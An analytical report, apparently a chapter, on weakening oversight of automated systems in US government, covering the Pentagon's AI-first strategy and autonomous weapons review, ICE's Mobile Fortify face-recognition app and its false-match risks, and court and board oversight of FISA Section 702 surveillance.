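Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, on 24 January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The White House cited "changing priorities" but had not given Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors.

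The office continued to criticise the department's leaders. Under an acting head, it reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had put an operation at risk by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. The report is good evidence that the staff kept some independence. But the law lets the secretary cite national security to block an inquiry into sensitive operational plans or intelligence, provided he tells Congress. An inspector would need those records to examine Maven.

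### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026 that together set out an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) In its AI strategy, the department says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its makers and users intend (Department of War, 2026). It also aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

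Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A supplier that accepts it cannot forbid a use that the law allows. The department argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, and that a company should not be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. The clause makes the department's own lawyers more important, because they interpret the law, which is the remaining limit. Hegseth had dismissed two of the department's most senior lawyers 11 months earlier.

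The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its testing rules and its senior review for a weapon that uses AI, without the "urgent military need" that the directive's own waiver requires. There is no public evidence that the board has done so. Bills to write the directive into law would prevent such waivers.

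The case for speed is strongest in defence against drones, which are cheap and change quickly. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). In November, Hegseth reissued his counter-drone guidance in corrected form to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). But most supervised counter-drone weapons that defend bases are already exempt from the senior review. If they reach troops slowly, contracting, budgets and ordinary testing are more likely causes, so these delays are a poor argument for relaxing the rules on weapons that hunt for targets.

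### Do the people who buy the weapons also clear them?

To a large extent, the Pentagon officials who review autonomous weapons also oversee their purchase or development, and the overlap has grown since June 2026. Under the 2023 directive, the under secretaries for acquisition and research already had a vote on weapons whose purchase or development they oversaw. But neither could approve a weapon without the agreement of the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

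On 29 June, Hegseth created a single manager for drones and other unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers small and medium-sized drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and the AI software that runs swarms. It leaves out current major acquisition programmes. Hegseth gave the manager these powers, among others:

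- directing budgets and purchases, and deciding when a programme moves to its next stage
- setting the safety certification standards
- overseeing operational tests and deciding when a system is ready for mass production
- halting the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows
- deciding what information about the systems is secret
- leading the department's discussions with Congress about them

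The same official can therefore choose a weapon, set its safety standard and judge its test results. Component heads must give the manager expedited support, and Hegseth's memorandum adds that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager can also contribute to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from other offices, so a tester on loan who delays a drone the manager wants to buy might receive a worse evaluation.

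Putting one person in charge makes responsibility clear, and a manager who sees every drone programme may notice a fault that several of them share. The manager can stop a weapon as well as hurry it along. But monthly progress reports on the portfolio to the deputy secretary will show when a weapon is late, while a rare targeting error may not appear until the weapon is in use.

Some separation remains. Hegseth did not abolish the senior review, the policy under secretary still leads on policy, and the department's general counsel supervises the manager's lawyers. The independent test director can also examine smaller programmes, but under Directive 3000.09 the director approves test plans only for major programmes and those designated for the office's oversight. The manager's portfolio excludes the current major programmes, so many of its weapons will get independent testing only if somebody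 designates them. The test director's office now has half its former staff.

The deputy secretary has the most obvious conflict of interest. He or she supervises the manager and chairs the board that advises the manager. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary also decides whether to waive the senior review. If the manager is behind schedule on a drone, a waiver would help the deputy's own programme. The board's founding members include the vice chairman and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, but not the under secretary for policy, the senior reviewer furthest from buying weapons. The policy office must coordinate its policies on unmanned systems with the manager, which gives the manager, who buys these systems, a say in any rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

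The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the people who buy autonomous weapons closer to the troops who use them. Hegseth announced on 30 September that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to equip and train its own forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the department would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops and engineers could adapt weapons as quickly as Ukraine does.

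Special Operations Command offers a precedent, since it both develops equipment and conducts operations. Troops who will carry a weapon into battle also have a strong interest in whether it works. They will quickly notice a drone that crashes or attacks their own side, but they are less likely to notice one that sometimes mistakes a farmer for a fighter, particularly if nobody checks who was killed. Faster feedback from the front therefore does not replace a separate examination of civilian harm.

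Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October. Owen West, who is leading the project, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's main link to commercial technology companies. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces rapidly. Creating such a command requires legislation, and officials plan to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, West and his deputy wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

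## Mobile Fortify: immigration agents and a face-recognition app

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that American immigration agents use to identify people they stop in the street. An agent photographs a person's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app. The app is a decision-support system because the agent decides whether to detain the person. Unlike a targeting officer, the agent can also question the person and ask for documents.

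### How a face search works

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates. To unlock a phone, the software compares a new template with one stored template, which is called verification. To identify a stranger, it compares the new template with every template in a database, scores each for similarity and returns the closest. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

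Every search has a closest match, even if the person isn't in the database, and only a similarity threshold stops the software from returning someone else's name. The app can therefore suggest who somebody might be but cannot confirm it, which is why a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* objects to the department's claims about identification.

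Suppose a face has probability *p* of falsely matching any one stranger's image, and the database holds *N* images. A search for someone who isn't in the database will produce *Np* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly 1 − e^(−*Np*). The rates in this table are invented.

| False-match rate per comparison | 1,000 images | 200 million images | 1.2 billion images |
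| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 18% | 70% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 2% | 11% |

With a false-match rate of one in a billion and a database of 200 million images, about 1,800 of every 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would return at least one false match. The real number would be somewhat lower because many images show the same person. People who are in the database are at less risk, since their own photograph will usually score highest.

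A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. A search that finds nothing isn't evidence that someone is in the country illegally, because a citizen born in the United States who never applied for a passport may have no photograph on file.

### What the app searches and what it keeps

The department launched Mobile Fortify around June 2025, according to *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a lawsuit by the state of Illinois and the city of Chicago. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE told its deportation staff in a leaked email to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The app first sends a photograph of the person's face to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check faces at airports and borders. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search IDENT, the department's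 main biometric database.

Fingerprints could help confirm or contradict a face match, at least for people whose prints are on file, but the documented procedure is to use them after a face search finds nothing.

The app also connects to records from the State Department, the FBI and the states, according to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher number of images. The two figures may cover different databases, and it is unclear how many images the app compares in a single scan.

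By January 2026, agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. The department keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that produce no match. People cannot refuse a scan. When CBP used the same matching service at airports, citizens could decline, and the agency kept their photographs only until it had verified their identity.

### A "definitive" match

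Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes Thompson as saying the officials also said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is in the country illegally. No written instruction to this effect is public.

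The officials were partly right about birth certificates. An American birth certificate normally has no photograph, so it cannot show that the person holding it is the person it names. That is a reason to keep checking, but it doesn't make the app's answer conclusive.

Even if the app identifies someone correctly, their record may be inaccurate or out of date, so the agent needs to know whether both the match and the record are right. The ACLU cites a 2019 federal ruling that ICE's databases were too unreliable to justify holding people. An appeals court vacated the resulting order in 2020 and sent the question back for more findings, so the ruling is weaker evidence than the ACLU suggests. But an outdated record could still lead an agent to wrongly detain someone who has since become a citizen, even after a correct face match.

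The department's 2023 directive on face recognition had addressed both problems. It barred officers from treating a match as the "sole basis" for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action, and it required tests for bias and reviews by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. The directive disappeared from the department's website between 14 and 19 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the privacy group and three people who had observed immigration agents at work. EPIC and Illinois say the department rescinded it.

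Other agencies still treat a match as a starting point. In a letter to the department's privacy chief, EPIC (2025) and other groups noted that CBP at the border and airport security both check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. Police departments usually say they use matches only as leads, although the ACLU notes that some have broken this rule and arrested innocent people.

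A case in Oregon shows why the rule matters. Agents detained a woman during a 2025 raid and scanned her face, and the app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The agent testified that he "didn't know" which name was correct, according to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*, an unsigned summary of WIRED's reporting. Agents still detained her because she spoke Spanish, was with people they suspected of being noncitizens, and was a "possible match".

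If that summary is right, the agent did not treat the app as definitive. He could see that at least one of the names was wrong, but he still counted the result as a reason to hold her. A reviewer who doubts a machine's answer provides little protection if he still counts it against the person. The app's error rate can't be estimated from one case, and the department has not published it.

The app can also correct an agent's mistake. Illinois describes Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen who was walking home from a gym in Chicago without identification. He told agents he was a citizen, but they accepted this only after they had handcuffed him, put him in their car and scanned his face. Without the app they might have held him longer. But they detained him before they had any match, and a scan would not have cleared a citizen with no photograph on file.

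The department has said little about how agents check a result. In October 2025, CBP confirmed that its agents were using the app, but the department told 404 Media it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In early 2026, the department told reporters that the app was lawful, that its matching threshold was deliberately high and that it searched only limited CBP immigration data. A high threshold would be a safeguard, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing the threshold, the size of the database and the number of wrong matches.

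### Arrest targets and weaker privacy review

The administration wanted more arrests, much as commanders in Gaza wanted more targets. In May 2025, the White House adviser Stephen Miller set a goal of at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. Government lawyers later told a court there was no quota. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters, Activists* (2025), a hostile commentary, says agencies had to make thousands of arrests a day.

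According to the Illinois complaint, a senior ICE official ordered agents to interview everyone they came across during an operation and arrest anyone they could deport. The agency calls people arrested this way "collaterals". They made up almost half of the nearly 550 arrests in the first two weeks of Operation Midway Blitz, the Chicago campaign that began in September 2025.

Illinois and Chicago also allege that ICE stopped requiring officers to complete a worksheet and have a supervisor approve it before an arrest. The worksheet listed the target's name, appearance, home, occupation and criminal history. Former officers said this check helped keep arrests within the law.

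The worksheet would also have made face matches easier to check. An agent who expects to find a particular man at a particular address can compare the app's result with the file, and a different name is a warning. When an agent stops a stranger in a car park, there is no expected name to check the result against. False matches are also more likely then, because the app has to search a huge database instead of comparing the man with one photograph.

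Agents have more incentive to accept the app's matches than to reject them. An agent who rejects a correct match loses an arrest, which a supervisor who counts arrests will notice. If the agent accepts a wrong match, the harm falls on somebody else, and the agent may never learn of the mistake if another office handles the case. This is an inference from the agents' situation. No published study has measured how often they reject the app's results, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people don't always defer to machines.

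Privacy officers at CBP and ICE could have required a full privacy assessment of Mobile Fortify before agents began using it. A preliminary analysis found that the app needed one, but the officers decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". EPIC noted in its letter that one of the assessments they cited covered people under investigation or subject to deportation, while agents can use the app on anyone they encounter. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported that the department approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews. The department's inventory of AI systems, published in January 2026, listed ICE's assessment of the app's effects as still in progress, months after ICE deployed it.

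Local police are now getting similar tools. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to offer a face-recognition app to potentially more than 1,000 agencies. Some local forces already have access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). An earlier app for local police, Mobile Identify, reportedly displayed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who receives only an instruction has no name, photograph or record to compare with the person's documents.

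### Lawsuits, an audit and bills in 2026

Illinois and Chicago sued on 12 January 2026, arguing that Congress had allowed the department to collect biometric data in the interior only from people already in deportation proceedings. According to the Chicago Sun-Times, quoted in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November because the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring it. Many agents had left Illinois by the time the state and city sued, so she considered the risk of future harm "speculation". She wrote that she "does not condone" the administration's conduct and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file a narrower complaint.

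She did not decide whether the app was lawful. Her reasoning makes oversight by courts difficult in practice, because an agency that moves its agents from city to city can leave before a state has assembled its case. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that thousands of agents were in Minnesota by early 2026, where they used the app in a campaign that led to about 4,000 arrests.

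People whose data the department still holds may have a better claim to standing. EPIC and the three observers sued in July under the Privacy Act, which restricts federal records about how people exercise their right to free speech. One observer, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent got out of his car and told her he had "facial recognition". The complaint alleges that the department keeps records on observers and uses them to cancel the observers' fast-track status at airports. In a separate suit filed in Maine in February, observers said agents had told them they were going into a database of "domestic terrorists". These allegations concern surveillance of people the agents may have identified correctly, so better accuracy would not address them.

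In February, the department's inspector general began auditing how the department collects, shares and secures biometric and other personal data for immigration enforcement. The audit could establish who has access to the photographs, but it might not count wrong matches because its subject is data handling. A 2024 audit had already found that ICE "did not effectively manage and secure its mobile devices".

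Democrats in Congress have proposed much stricter limits. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced on 5 February, would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and require them to delete the data. It would also let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). A narrower bill from Thompson would confine the app to ports of entry. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

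### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a different safeguard for remote biometric identification, the identification of people, usually at a distance, without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule covers two of the five conditions for effective oversight, competence and authority, but it doesn't guarantee the reviewers time, independent evidence or protection from a superior who wants an arrest.

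The Act's explanatory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two judging independently, as it does when a second person approves a military target. Face searches make that unlikely, because the software selects strangers who look like the person being searched for, and a resemblance that fools one reviewer will often fool the other.

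Only some kinds of training help. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates from face-recognition software. Australian passport officers, who used such software at work, made errors on about half of the adult faces and did no better than students. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Two street agents looking at the same phone might therefore be a poorer check than one specialist, or one agent with a passport to compare.

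The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A European version of Mobile Fortify could therefore be exempt from the two-person rule if a government judged that waiting for a second reviewer would hamper its officers. Another provision would still forbid police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output, much as the 2023 American directive does.

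The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting system like Lavender would not need a second reviewer, even though a mistake could kill the person it identified. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. An ordinary immigration check would not qualify merely because a minister called migration a threat, but a government could try to claim the exclusion for a shared database. The rules on high-risk systems, including the second-reviewer requirement, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

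### Officers checking alerts in London

London's police tested live face recognition in ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software raised an alert, officers looked at the two images and decided whether to stop the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended the last six trials and followed 42 alerts.

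| What happened | Alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Officers rejected the match on the screen | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers rejected 16 matches. If all 16 were wrong, which nobody checked, officers caught about half of the 30 known false matches. On that assumption, the error share among alerts with a known outcome fell from 79% before review to 64% among the people officers stopped. Officers still stopped the wrong person more often than the right one. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to act.

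The Metropolitan Police disputed this and said the system made an error about once in 1,000 cases. Both figures can be right, because the police counted everyone who walked past the camera and the researchers counted only alerts. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the researchers' figure, since the police figure shows the risk to a passer-by.

The technology has improved much since then. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, at a match threshold the police used. It found about one false alert per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At lower thresholds, black people were more likely to trigger a false alert. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than 3 million faces, made 962 arrests and reported ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved black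 people, although ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely.

NEC also supplies Mobile Fortify, according to the department's AI inventory, but London's results don't apply to a much larger database. Assuming, roughly, that London's watchlists averaged 15,000 faces, the force had about one false alert per 5 billion comparisons. At the same rate, a search of 200 million images would produce a false match for about 4% of people who weren't in the database, and a search of 1.2 billion would do so for about 22%. The department may use a stricter threshold or search fewer images, which would lower these figures.

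London police can also stop someone the software has misidentified. In February 2024 they held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for about 20 minutes near London Bridge and asked for his fingerprints. They released him after he showed them a copy of his passport. ICE officials reportedly said their agents need not accept a document over the software's match.

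## Section 702: a court and a board overseeing mass surveillance

Immigration agents scan faces in the street without a judge's approval. American intelligence agencies face more outside scrutiny when they use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008, Section 702 has let them obtain foreigners' emails, messages and calls from American companies, under rules that a special court reviews every year. An independent board has also examined the programme, and officials have counted how often the FBI searches the collected communications for information about Americans. These counts offer a rare chance to measure whether outside overseers changed what an agency did.

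### Who the agencies may target

A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and the agency must expect to obtain foreign intelligence. Permanent residents of the United States count as Americans for this purpose. The target doesn't have to be a suspected spy or terrorist, because foreign intelligence includes information that relates to American foreign policy. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

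An analyst enters a phone number or email address that the target uses, and the provider must hand over the communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than in 2023. ODNI says the law does not permit bulk collection, since analysts must justify each target separately, but the programme still gathers communications on a very large scale.

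If a professor in Ohio exchanges emails with a targeted engineer in Turkey, the agencies receive her messages along with his, although the law forbids them to target her. They call this incidental collection, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

A *query* is a search of communications that an agency already holds. An FBI agent can search for the professor's email address and read what she wrote to the engineer without getting a warrant, but the agent must have a specific factual reason to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025, that was about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

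### What the surveillance court approves

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. When the government wants to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, a judge must normally find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court issued 278 orders in 2025 under this and similar rules, covering about 606 targets.

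Under Section 702, judges review annual certifications and procedures instead of approving individual targets. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit the certifications, which describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want, along with the procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The court decides whether these satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Its two approvals in 2025 covered the collection on all of that year's targets.

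This gives the judges influence similar to that of the Israeli commanders who set Lavender's threshold, since one decision affects hundreds of thousands of cases. Unlike those commanders, the judges have no need for more targets. But they see little of the work themselves. Lawyers at the Department of Justice (DOJ) review every National Security Agency (NSA) targeting decision after it is made, and the government must report to the court each violation it identifies. The judges therefore get most of their information from the branch of government they oversee.

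### Improper FBI searches

In 2018 the court found the FBI's search procedures inconsistent with the Constitution. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the reasons were "repeated noncompliant queries" and poor records of searches about Americans. In 2019 the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to record a justification for each search. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to set up an Office of Internal Auditing, but Justice Department reviewers kept finding violations.

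A court opinion from April 2022 described some of the FBI's Section 702 query violations. An analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that foreigners were trying to influence it. Reviewers concluded that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign activity. FBI staff also ran more than 20,000 searches about people linked to groups suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department later decided that these searches were unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article.

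The FBI made a simpler change in the summer of 2021, when it began requiring agents to select the Section 702 data if they wanted to search it. Until then, an agent searching the bureau's files could search that data by default, perhaps without intending to. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

Congress wrote many of the new rules into law in April 2024 and added others. FBI staff need a written reason and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer before they search Section 702 data for information about an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Congress also banned FBI searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that prosecutors or litigants must preserve or disclose.

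The FBI initially let only lawyers approve the searches. It later considered letting non-lawyer supervisors approve some searches, but told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it had decided against this for the time being. Keeping approval with lawyers is probably better, because an agent's supervisor also wants the investigation to succeed.

### How much of the fall in searches is real

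The official count of FBI searches about Americans fell from 3.4 million in 2021 to 7,413 in 2025. Figures up to 2022 appeared under two counting methods, an old one that included repeated searches for the same term and a new one that counts each term once.

| Twelve months to November | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 3.4 million | 2.96 million |
| 2022 | 204,000 | 119,383 |
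| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

Comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 therefore slightly exaggerates the fall. The 2021 figure was also unusually high. ODNI attributed about 1.9 million of that year's searches to foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure, which led the FBI to search for possible victims in large batches. Without those searches, about a million remain under the new method, and the fall to 119,383 the next year is still nearly 90%.

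The counting method has not changed since, and the count fell by another 94% between 2022 and 2025. The method can overstate the number of Americans involved. If a batch of 50 search terms refers to one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI counts 50 searches about Americans. Batches accounted for 3,486 searches in 2025.

It can also miss searches altogether. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an "advanced filter" in an FBI system, according to the legal website Just Security. Such a filter can narrow a foreign target's messages to those exchanged with a particular person. If that person is American, the result is much the same as searching for her name, but the FBI had not counted these searches as queries. The department spent several months deciding whether they were queries, and the FBI disabled the function in early 2025. The counts for 2024 and 2025, and possibly earlier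 years, are therefore incomplete.

Uncounted searches probably don't explain the fall. Cancelling out the decline since 2022 would take about 112,000 such searches in 2025, and the filter was unavailable for most of that year. If agents had relied on the filter for tens of thousands of searches, many of those should have reappeared as ordinary queries once it was gone, but the official count rose by only 1,895. ODNI calls this a slight increase, although it is 34%.

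But the count may still leave out other tools. When the court renewed the programme in March 2026, the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, according to New York Times reporting quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The government had not published that ruling by late June.

The number of improper searches matters more than the total, since an agency can reduce its searches without choosing them any better. HSToday reported that the FBI's audit office found 96% of searches followed the rules after the changes of 2021 and 2022, up from about 82% before. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a later rate of 98.9%. If the 96% applied to all searches in 2022 and the 98.9% to all those in 2025, improper searches fell from about 4,800 to about 80. These are rough estimates, because the audits covered different sets of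 searches and auditors cannot check a search that the FBI didn't record.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) also found substantially fewer improper searches. But it examined only about a year and would not conclude that the problem was "entirely in the past", according to CQ-Roll Call (2025).

The large fall in FBI searches looks like a response to pressure on the FBI in particular, which the court had criticised and Congress had placed under new rules. At the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, the number of search terms about Americans instead rose from 3,755 to 7,724 between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies have different jobs and count slightly differently.

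The court shares the credit with the Justice Department reviewers who found the violations, the FBI engineers who changed the default setting, and Congress, which had the power to let the programme expire. ODNI also mentions "individual caution" among FBI staff. That caution may have prevented some useful searches, such as those that identify the victims of a hacking campaign, but no published figures show how many.

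### Is the court a rubber stamp?

Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it works in secret, usually hears only the government and refuses very few applications. But the approval rate leaves out applications that the government revised or withdrew before a ruling.

For example, on 20 February 2025 the court refused the government's request for a new Section 702 certification to collect intelligence on drug trafficking. The judge thought the application generally met the legal requirements but wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to include a stricter test for information about Americans. Such information must be *necessary* to understand or counter the threat, whereas information about foreigners need only relate to it. The agencies amended their procedures, and the court approved them on 9 April. A tally of final outcomes would count this case as a government success without showing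 that the court had required changes.

In January 2025 the court also denied an FBI request to use a classified technique for ordinary intelligence wiretaps. The FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or account it wanted to monitor.

So the court does more than approve whatever it receives, but it can be criticized for acting slowly. It found serious violations in 2018, but the large fall in searches came only after mid-2021, and the FBI kept its access to the data in the meantime. The judges can end or restrict that access. They may have hesitated because the FBI could then have missed a real threat, but the agency had less reason to fix the problems quickly as long as it expected the next approval.

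The court's corrections also apply to rules and patterns. If an analyst wrongly decides that an engineer in Turkey is likely to have foreign intelligence, the judge who approved the procedures won't see that decision unless someone reports it. Outside lawyers can argue for privacy when the court appoints them, but they too depend largely on what the agencies disclose.

### Dismissing the watchdogs

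The president cannot dismiss the judges, but he has more power over the other overseers. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine counterterrorism programmes and advise on their effects on privacy. The board has five seats and can see classified material. It cannot stop a programme, and its main power is to tell Congress and the public what it finds.

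In September 2023 the board's three Democratic members outvoted its two Republicans on Section 702. They recommended that Congress require the surveillance court's approval before agencies read the results of most searches about Americans. All three lost their posts in January 2025.

Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails on 21 January asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and President Trump dismissed them along with the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term was about to end. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the 2023 vote, but they removed all three members of the majority.

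LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law gives board members fixed terms but doesn't expressly require the president to have a reason for removing them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled the dismissals illegal and ordered both men reinstated. If the president could dismiss members at will, he wrote, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports.

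In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order while it considered the case. In October it postponed the hearing until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). It is unclear whether the court has since issued a final ruling. Even if LeBlanc and Felten eventually win, they will have missed the 2026 debate over renewing Section 702.

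The dismissals left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act formally. It still published a review of privacy safeguards in September 2025 and a report on Section 702 in April 2026. The 2026 report found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). The figure is good evidence that the programme is useful to the president, but it doesn't show whether agencies need to search for Americans without a warrant.

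The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing had even less protection. Kash Patel, the FBI director and a former critic of the bureau's surveillance, closed it in May 2025. Its duties went to the inspection division, which also handles shootings by agents and allegations of misconduct, according to The Independent (2025). The closure was part of a wider reorganisation. The inspector general later found that the FBI and the Justice Department could coordinate their audits better, but also credited the office with helping the FBI follow the rules. *Section 702 By the Numbers*, dated March 2026, still lists the office as one of the reviewers of every search about an American, ten months after it reportedly closed.

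The Justice Department's audits continue because Congress required them in 2024. That requirement makes them harder to abolish than an office created by an attorney general's order, but the auditors still work for an attorney general whom the president can fire. The court would know much less about improper searches if the auditors became less willing to report them.

### The missed deadline in 2026

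Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate did not agree. Congress then extended the law again, to 12 June.

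In the spring, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal supporter and housing finance official, to lead ODNI temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. The Director of National Intelligence co-signs the certifications, so members of Congress who distrusted the director had less reason to trust the programme's internal safeguards.

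The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection did not stop. Orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and companies must still hand over data. Yahoo tested a similar provision in 2008 by refusing to comply after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and the court ruled against it, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement.

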